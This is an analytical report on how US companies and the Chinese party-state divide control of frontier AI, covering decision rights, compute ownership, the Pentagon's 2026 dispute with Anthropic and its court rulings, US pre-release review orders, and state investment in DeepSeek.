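# State Control and Company Control of Advanced AI as a Source of Great-Power Friction in the 2030s

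## What it means for a state or a company to control advanced AI

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. In the United States, private companies build it, and the federal government increasingly tries to direct them. In China, most of it comes from privately founded companies that the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it runs, already steers. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. It is unclear whether this difference in control could itself cause conflict between great powers in the 2030s, since the two countries may well clash over AI this powerful no matter who runs the laboratories.

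A company or institute that trains frontier AI is called a frontier lab. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model. Some labs publish their weights for anyone to download. These are called open weights, and the developer cannot later withdraw them. Training and running a model also take compute, which means AI chips and the data centres that house them. Data centres are enormous, expensive and visible from the air, while weights fit on a few storage drives and cost almost nothing to copy. A government that wants control can therefore find a data centre much more easily than it can find every copy of a model's weights.

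### Seven decision rights

In practice, control of advanced AI consists of seven decision rights, which different parties can hold: owning the system, directing its training, holding its weights, releasing it, granting access to it, setting its permitted uses and shutting it down.

Ownership of advanced AI includes both the lab and the computers it uses, which often have different owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Ownership can also be hard to see. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traced 18.1% of the Chinese lab Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of them on the direct share register.

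Directing training means deciding what a model learns and how capable to make it. Releasing a model means deciding whether outsiders get it, and in what form. A lab that sells access over the internet can later withdraw it, but a lab that publishes the model's weights gives up the right to decide who has access, what they do with the model, and when it stops running.

Control of advanced AI includes the power to choose which customers and countries get access to a model, to decide what those customers may do with it, and to shut it down once it is running. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the right to set permitted uses in late 2025 and early 2026, as Adam Segal recounts in *The AI Balance of Power*.

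The table sorts these rights under four arrangements in their pure form. In a company-led system, private firms hold most of the rights. In a state-steered system, firms are privately run but the state can direct their main choices. In a state-run project, a government owns AI development or commands it directly. In a joint international project, several governments share the rights under an agreement.

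| Decision right | Company-led system | State-steered system | State-run project | Joint international project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Founders and shareholders; cloud companies own much of the compute | Founders and private investors, often beside state funds | The government | Member states, or a body they set up |
| Directing training | Company managers | Company managers, inside goals and content rules from the state | A ministry, military command or national laboratory | A board on which members vote |
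| Holding the weights | The company | The company, within easy legal reach of the state | The government | The joint body, or each member with its own copy |
| Releasing | The company | The company, with a state veto | The government | Members, by agreed procedure |
| Granting access | The company, within export law | The company, though the state can open or close markets | The government | Members, under the founding agreement |
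| Setting permitted uses | The company's terms of service, within general law | The state for security and politics, the company for the rest | The government | The founding agreement |
| Shutting down | The company; courts or emergency powers in rare cases | The company or the state | The government | The board on paper; the host country in practice |

No country matches a column exactly. The US government has tried to control who can hold model weights. The Commerce Department put export controls on some unpublished weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A November 2025 executive order also put the Department of Energy in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. This moves the US slightly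 closer to the state-run column, but the programme does not replace any private lab. Europe's shared supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, is probably the closest to a working joint project, though it pools machines and is not a frontier lab.

A government can also move rightwards across the table one cell at a time. It might gain a veto over releases one year and a say over foreign customers the next. Gaining decision rights over AI firms without taking ownership of them is usually called soft nationalisation. Foreign observers may find it hard to tell when a company's decisions have become the state's.

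### Who pays, and who owns the machines

Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that for half a century public money drove the discoveries that mattered most to American power, including nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. AI has not followed this pattern. By Segal's figures, the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

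Newer figures show a wider gap between private and federal spending on AI. Stanford HAI estimates that American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. It also identified about $20.4 billion in AI-related federal contracts and grants from 2013 through 2024, including just under $6 billion in 2024.

These comparisons are rougher than they look because some private investment pays for offices and advertising, Segal's federal figure leaves out defence, and public procurement records leave out classified work. But private money in 2025 was nearly fifty times public money in 2024, and a gap that large would remain even with considerable measurement error.

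China's private investment was $12.4 billion in 2025, about one twenty-third of the American sum, as Quartz reported from the same index. That understates Chinese spending. Government guidance funds, which are state-backed pools of capital for favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Spread evenly, that would be about $8 billion a year, far too little to close the gap. The money matters more because it makes state-backed funds shareholders in AI firms.

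Computing power, like money, has shifted towards companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. It classes their owners as companies, public bodies (governments and universities) or mixtures of the two. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. In 2019 the top machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost around $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built for an estimated $7 billion, more than ten times the cost of the most expensive government machine.

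The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single new entry can change the shares. The shift from public to private ownership is a more reliable finding, because governments publicise their machines more than companies do and the missing ones are therefore probably private.

Pilz and colleagues place about 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

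Figures that split each country's compute between private and state owners are harder to find. The closest substitute is Stanford HAI's count of supercomputers that are wholly or partly public, which includes 85 in China by 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. The count does not account for size, and a government cluster may be far smaller than Colossus. Still, it is consistent with the Chinese state owning more of the equipment itself.

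Advanced AI has few owners, and many other countries now want sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity they can run without another country's permission. Projects under that label made up around 15% of the chip designer Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, seem to own most of these projects. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to an analysis in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

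Governments can use compute they don't own by renting it from cloud companies, but company control more surely limits what they know about AI. Pilz and colleagues warn that when companies run most of the leading systems, officials struggle to track what models can do or even how much AI infrastructure their own country has. Segal similarly notes that the labs hold most of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses. A government can therefore come to regard frontier AI as vital to national security while holding hardly any of the rights in the table's first column, which gives it a fairly strong motive to want some of them back.

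### Are the companies sovereign?

In 2021, before most of this money arrived, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in "The Technopolar Moment", an article for *Foreign Affairs*, that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space. In his own summary of the article, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he pointed to the days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. The companies acted on their own initiative, while Congress and the courts did nothing. Bremmer granted that the East India Company and the oil giants had also been powerful, but argued that they worked on physical territory and through governments, whereas technology companies made the space they govern and write its rules.

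He also divided the companies by ambition. Globalist firms want states to leave them alone, nationalist firms end up serving their home state, and techno-utopian founders expect to take over the state's work. Foreign governments have the most reason to treat nationalist firms as arms of their home states.

Bremmer himself supplied the best reply, which is that corporations exist only because states' laws create them, and their servers, money and staff are all on some state's territory. States therefore have power over companies, but may be unable or unwilling to use it. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) quotes the scholar S. Coroado, who similarly does not expect technology companies to replace states, because those with economic power do not necessarily seek political power, and economic power may be unable to replace it. Coroado worries that firms this rich can capture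 politics, or at times ignore it.

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) takes a view closer to Bremmer's, suggesting that the most important divide in AI may be less between East and West or North and South than between public and private. Part of his evidence is that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's index tracked for 2022. In a footnote he concedes that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies to reinforce their own power. That exception is central to a comparison of the United States and China, because it applies to China.

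By 2025 Bremmer had revised the argument in a second *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Technopolar Paradox". In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he acknowledged that states had reasserted their power. Washington had banned exports of advanced chips and blacklisted Chinese firms, and Beijing had reined in its technology sector. Company power had also grown. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage near Crimea to support a drone attack on Russian ships, Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

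The episode is good evidence that a company can hold the right to grant access during a war. It is weaker evidence of sovereignty, since Bremmer describes American officials failing to persuade Musk but does not say they tried to compel him.

Bremmer now sees two poles, a United States in which a few firms shape public policy and a China in which firms serve the party. He thinks they are converging in practice because both put power and control ahead of consent and accountability. If he is right, the difference between the two systems should matter less each year as a cause of friction.

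Singh and Reuel object to the whole picture of a contest between states and firms. Power runs both ways, they argue, and this gives four possible relationships:

- A state can strengthen its firms. The Trump administration did so when it repealed the previous administration's AI order and backed Stargate, a data-centre venture that plans to invest up to $500 billion.
- A state can weaken firms, as the European Union does with its Digital Services Act, under which regulators can fine a large platform up to 6% of its annual turnover.
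- A firm can strengthen a state. The Chinese lab DeepSeek censors its models' answers on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Taiwan, and hundreds of Chinese products and government services use its models.
- A firm can weaken a state, perhaps without meaning to. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election.

They offer one main case for each relationship and no measure of power, so they cannot settle who gained on balance, and they admit that a company's intentions are often unclear. The scheme is also incomplete for disputes between countries because it pairs a firm with one state at a time, while their own examples affect more than one. Facebook weakened two rival states. It was a channel for Russian interference in the United States, and it carried so much dissent over Ukraine that Russia banned it in 2022. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January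 2025 strengthened Beijing's claim to technological self-reliance and set off a heavy sale of American technology shares. A government can welcome a company's act that another country sees as an attack.

### Friction, and three explanations for it

A great power is a state with enough military, economic and technological strength that states well beyond its region must plan around it. The United States and China are far ahead of other states in frontier AI. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30, according to Quartz. Russia is a great power because of its arsenal, but it is a minor power in AI. The European Union has a huge market and rules that bind foreign firms, but few frontier labs.

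Friction means conflict between states, and it helps to rank it by seriousness:

1. Accusation. One government publicly blames another for what its AI, or its companies' AI, did.
2. Economic restriction. Export bans, sanctions and bans on foreign models belong here, including the American controls on selling advanced AI chips to China.
3. Covert action. This takes in theft of weights, sabotage, hacking and secret influence campaigns, such as the Moscow-based operation that, according to the US Treasury, aimed AI-generated disinformation at American voters in 2024.
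4. Military threat. A state mobilises forces, or warns that it will attack a data centre or some other target.
5. Force. It carries out the attack.

The steps are listed in order of seriousness, not in the order they happen. Governments skip steps, and a covert operation may lead to an accusation years later or never.

One possible source of friction is the difference between state and company control. American officials may treat anything a Chinese lab does as an act of the Chinese government, while Chinese officials may refuse to believe that the US government cannot restrain an American lab. The governments can also promise different things, since one without the right to stop a release cannot easily guarantee that none will happen.

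In the spillover version, a government and its own firms struggle over decision rights, and other countries are harmed when a supplier cuts them off or changes its terms overnight. Segal raises a similar worry when he warns that foreign partners may stop trusting American AI if Washington oversteps or politicises its relations with the labs. This kind of harm can occur even if the countries involved have the same system of control, and a fight between Beijing and a Chinese lab could also cause it.

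The capability explanation, which competes with both of the others, is that AI this powerful would cause friction under any form of control. Researchers at MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describe a belief that the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, resembles the race for the atomic bomb, with geopolitical victory for whoever gets there first. That belief does not depend on who owns the lab, so a leader who holds it will fear a rival's start-up as much as a rival's state laboratory. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for a nationwide push towards self-reliance in AI hardware and software, whereas earlier Chinese documents had still called for international cooperation. His call also seems to reflect worry about dependence more than worry about American corporate governance. How much weight the capability explanation deserves depends partly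 on how far the technology advances. Segal expects superintelligence to transform the entire strategic landscape if the labs reach it, but he does not assume they will.

The three explanations predict different things. If the contrast explanation is right, countries with different systems of control should clash more than countries with similar ones at the same level of capability, and friction should ease as their systems become more alike. If the spillover explanation is right, disputes abroad should closely follow domestic fights and concern the right to make the same decisions. If the capability explanation is right, friction should rise as models improve and as the gap between rivals shifts, and a change in who controls the labs should make little difference.

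Fear of a rival's AI capability and differences in who controls the AI could both contribute to friction. Fear could supply the motive, while control determines how a dispute begins, how fast it escalates beyond accusation, and whether anyone on the other side has the authority to stop it. It is hard to work out how much of the friction would remain if both countries ran their labs in the same way.

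## How the United States government influences privately owned AI companies

No single law lets the US government run a frontier lab. The government influences the labs with narrower tools, most of which Congress designed for factories or computer networks. It is a large customer, and it can bar a supplier from its contracts, order companies to put defence work first, ask for early access to new models, and buy shares. Each tool covers only some of the seven decision rights.

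### Procurement and the Anthropic dispute

AI contracts usually include the supplier's usage policy, so buying AI raises the question of which uses are allowed. An agency that dislikes the terms can negotiate or buy from another supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon did both, and also tried to punish the company that had turned it down.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

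Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

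In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not foresee the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for the latter.

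The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a company embedding itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

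Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

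Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he signed the formal determination under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The day after Hegseth signed, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and had also written the risk assessment against it.

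### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, once for each law. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, and in April the government appealed that order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (AP, 2026). In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found against the government on nearly every claim.

The law before Judge Lin was Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed to keep saboteurs and foreign spies out of military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks, and she did not think a supplier became an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. Anthropic then showed that it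 cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government dropped the claim and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

Lin also found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding military contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

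The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). In April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's order under it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the order by two votes to one.

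FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" imply that it requires bad intent. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought the law depends on what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons.

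The majority and Lin also emphasised different facts. Lin focused on Anthropic's inability to do anything to a model already in the Pentagon's hands, while Katsas focused on what the company could do before delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as saying that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage". Both points can be true, because a company that cannot access a delivered model still decides what the next one will refuse.

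The evidence that Claude would fail in this way was fairly weak. The majority relied partly on refusals at a government agency. Lin's record describes a 2025 incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin found it undisputed that, before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

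The wording of the two laws explains why the designation survived in one court and fell in the other, but not why the courts disagreed over free speech. The cases rested on the same facts, according to a Mondaq guide for contractors, yet Lin found retaliation where the D.C. Circuit saw a failed contract negotiation. The timing supports the D.C. Circuit majority, because the Pentagon had asked for the "all lawful uses" clause months before the public quarrel. But Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown, which is hard to reconcile with a dispute about a contract term alone. The courts probably also disagreed because Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott, which look more like punishment than the narrower procurement order before the D.C. Circuit.

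Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed FASCSA at threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, while Lin's permanent injunction prevents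 the agencies from enforcing the wider ban.

### What exclusion achieves

The order that survived is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It applies to work done under a Pentagon contract, so a contractor can generally keep using Claude in unrelated commercial or office work, though it may have to document the separation. By mid-October the Pentagon still had not posted the formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes that step as necessary for applying the exclusion broadly.

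Exclusion can still hurt a company badly. In the California case, Anthropic estimated, without rebuttal, that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100% and its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Other labs will have noticed that risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would also make a logistics firm a supply chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company for threatening to cut off a customer who does not pay.

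The ruling also shifts the government's influence from how models may be used towards how they are trained. If trained refusals count as manipulation, a lab that wants Pentagon work has a reason to consider the Pentagon's wishes when it decides what a model should refuse to do, even if no official orders it to.

But excluding Anthropic did not get the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude, and it had to replace the model. MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation* reported that the replacement was about two-thirds complete by July, with OpenAI and Google among the new suppliers. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).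 Those limits may be weaker than Anthropic's in practice, and Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Still, the Pentagon seems to have ended up with a supplier that publicly claims almost the same two limits. Other agencies, meanwhile, kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a newer and more capable model that the government wanted for cyber defence.

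### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from industry. Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump has since revoked, used the act to make developers report large training runs and safety test results.

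The Defense Production Act most clearly applies to a lab's right to decide who gets access to its models. If a lab already sells a model, a priority order could require it to serve the Pentagon before other customers, even if it would rather not. Wilful disobedience is a crime with a maximum fine of only $10,000, but the law also allows up to a year in prison, which would presumably worry executives more.

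It is much less clear that the government could use the Defense Production Act to remove a company's usage policy. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier can normally reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if the order is for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms, since every version of its military policy had included them. The Pentagon could have replied that a limit on lawful military operations is not a term of sale in the ordinary sense. No court has settled this question for an AI model.

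Forcing a lab to change the model itself would be even harder. Claude's developers cannot patch it like ordinary software, and according to Lin's order they have to train a new model to replace the old one. To remove refusals that come from training, the government would therefore have to make a lab's engineers build a model the lab had chosen not to build. The engineers might do it badly, and officials would struggle to tell whether they had.

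The Defense Production Act does not offer a clear route to seizing the weights. Its original powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. A president could still ask Congress for such authority, and in a war Congress might well agree.

The threat did not sway Anthropic, which refused two days after hearing it. Hegseth then chose to exclude the company. Trump still used some compulsion in his order of 27 February, warning of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

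### Early access and control over release

The government's influence over AI model releases depends almost entirely on companies' agreement. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, expanded its arrangements with AI companies. The new agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

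Some officials wanted more state control. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump called off the signing of a version of the order on 21 May, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Rivalry with China, often an argument for more state control of AI, in this case led the president to accept less.

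The executive order Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to let the government review frontier models for 30 days before release. Trump agreed once he felt that the industry accepted the 30-day window, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The order also tells agencies to design a classified process for deciding which models the government wants to see, and to choose "trusted partners" who will get early access too, which gives officials some influence over who receives a model first. But the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. A lab can therefore decline a review, or release a model after an unfavourable one, without breaking the order.

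Two episodes in 2026 show that the government has more influence over releases than the wording of the order implies. The government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at officials' request. The OpenAI delay is the clearer case of influence by consent. Companies have good reasons to comply, because the government buys their products, decides on their export licences and can penalise them for refusing, as Anthropic had found out.

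In August the White House turned the June order into a working framework and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. It does not plan to publish the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Foreign governments cannot see the rules either, so when an American company postpones a model, officials in Beijing or Brussels cannot check whether Washington influenced the decision.

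The administration then sought promises about how the labs run themselves. In late September, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic signed while the administration was still defending its designation of the company as a national security risk. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding rules.

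On 3 December officials met the companies again to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing the White House statement, reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to review compliance by that date. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord may still give officials information about the labs' internal work that they have mostly lacked, but it leaves decisions about training and release with the companies.

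### Ownership

The US government has also become a shareholder, though mainly in companies other than AI labs. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company in subsidies. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its corporate holdings have since grown to more than 40.

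Soft nationalisation by shareholding would depend more on the rights attached to the government's shares than on their number. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government obtained a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. The government's far larger stake in Intel gives him hardly any say over what Intel makes. A golden share in a frontier lab could let the president veto releases or foreign customers.

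The government can also take a share of a company's revenue without owning part of the company. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. That December, Trump announced that the government would take 25% of sales of a more powerful chip to China. These deals give the government a financial interest in sales that its own export controls are meant to limit.

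Private shareholders currently own the AI labs, but two proposals would give the public a stake. OpenAI has suggested a 5% stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 50%. If the shares carried ordinary voting rights, a 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but very little power, while a 50% stake would be enough to block any shareholder vote. Even a 50% stake would not by itself let officials direct a training run, because managers make those decisions and shareholders mostly choose the directors who appoint the managers.

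### Who holds the seven rights today

The table shows the seven rights as they stood in the United States in early December 2026. The government has gained the most control over permitted uses and release. Its gains on permitted uses depend on an unfinished appeal, and those on release depend on the companies' continued cooperation.

| Decision right | Who holds it now | What the government can do | Where its influence stops |
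|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Private shareholders own the labs, and cloud companies own much of the compute | Buy shares, as it did in Intel, or attach special rights to them | The Intel stake brings little control |
| Directing training | Company managers | Exclude a supplier from Pentagon contracts over refusals trained into its model | It cannot easily force a lab to train a different model |
| Holding the weights | The lab, plus the Pentagon or its contractors for models delivered to defence systems | Keep running a delivered model, subject to contract | New versions come only from the lab |
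| Releasing | The lab | Ask for 30 days' early access, or for a delay | The June order creates no licensing power |
| Granting access | The lab, within export law | Choose trusted partners for early access, control exports, and possibly demand priority under the Defense Production Act | No court has tested the act on an AI model |
| Setting permitted uses | Disputed: the lab writes the terms and the Pentagon can refuse to buy on them | Require "all lawful uses" and exclude a supplier that refuses | It loses the excluded model, and the D.C. Circuit may rehear the case |
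| Shutting down | The lab for services it runs, and the Pentagon or its contractors for delivered models | Stop its own agencies using a model | Lin's injunction bars the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban on Anthropic |

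## How the Chinese party-state steers privately founded AI companies

No Chinese law puts the state in charge of a frontier lab either. Founders and managers run DeepSeek and Moonshot and decide what to train. But the party-state needs their agreement for far fewer things than Washington does. Officials can keep a model off the domestic market, reverse a company's sale to a foreign buyer and bar its founders from leaving the country. A company has little hope that a court will overrule these decisions the way Judge Lin overruled the Pentagon. The state also invests in the labs and owns some of the computing power they use, though so far its shares have given it little formal control.

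### Capital

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Staff losses forced it to seek outside investment, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026). Researchers had left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and DeepSeek could not offer convincing share options until outside investors had valued the company.

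DeepSeek's funding round raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang supplied around 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that the commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The only exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which bought into DeepSeek directly and got votes and no lock-up.

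These terms come from the news site The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify them. But the Wall Street Journal's sources confirmed the direct investment and put it at around $150 million, about 2% of the money raised (Mint, *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*). At the valuation of roughly 400 billion yuan reported by Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, the investment bought about a quarter of one percent of the company.

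A stake that small cannot block anything by itself, because Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major changes such as a merger, and Liang has more than that. The fund can inspect the accounts, attend shareholders' meetings and sell when it likes. It probably has much more influence than its votes give it, because the state behind it also licenses DeepSeek's products and will decide whether the company can list its shares.

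Tiny state holdings matter more when they carry special rights, as the golden share in US Steel does. In 2021 a state-backed company took a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. DeepSeek has not disclosed its investment terms, so it is unclear whether the state's stake there carries any such right.

Liang kept almost everything. The state fund had planned to lead the round, according to the Journal's sources. He led it himself with his own money, which few founders could have done. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that he suspended a second round in July, partly because he was frustrated that remarks attributed to him at an investor meeting had gone viral. The remarks were also awkward for Beijing because they concerned China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent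 lag behind the United States.

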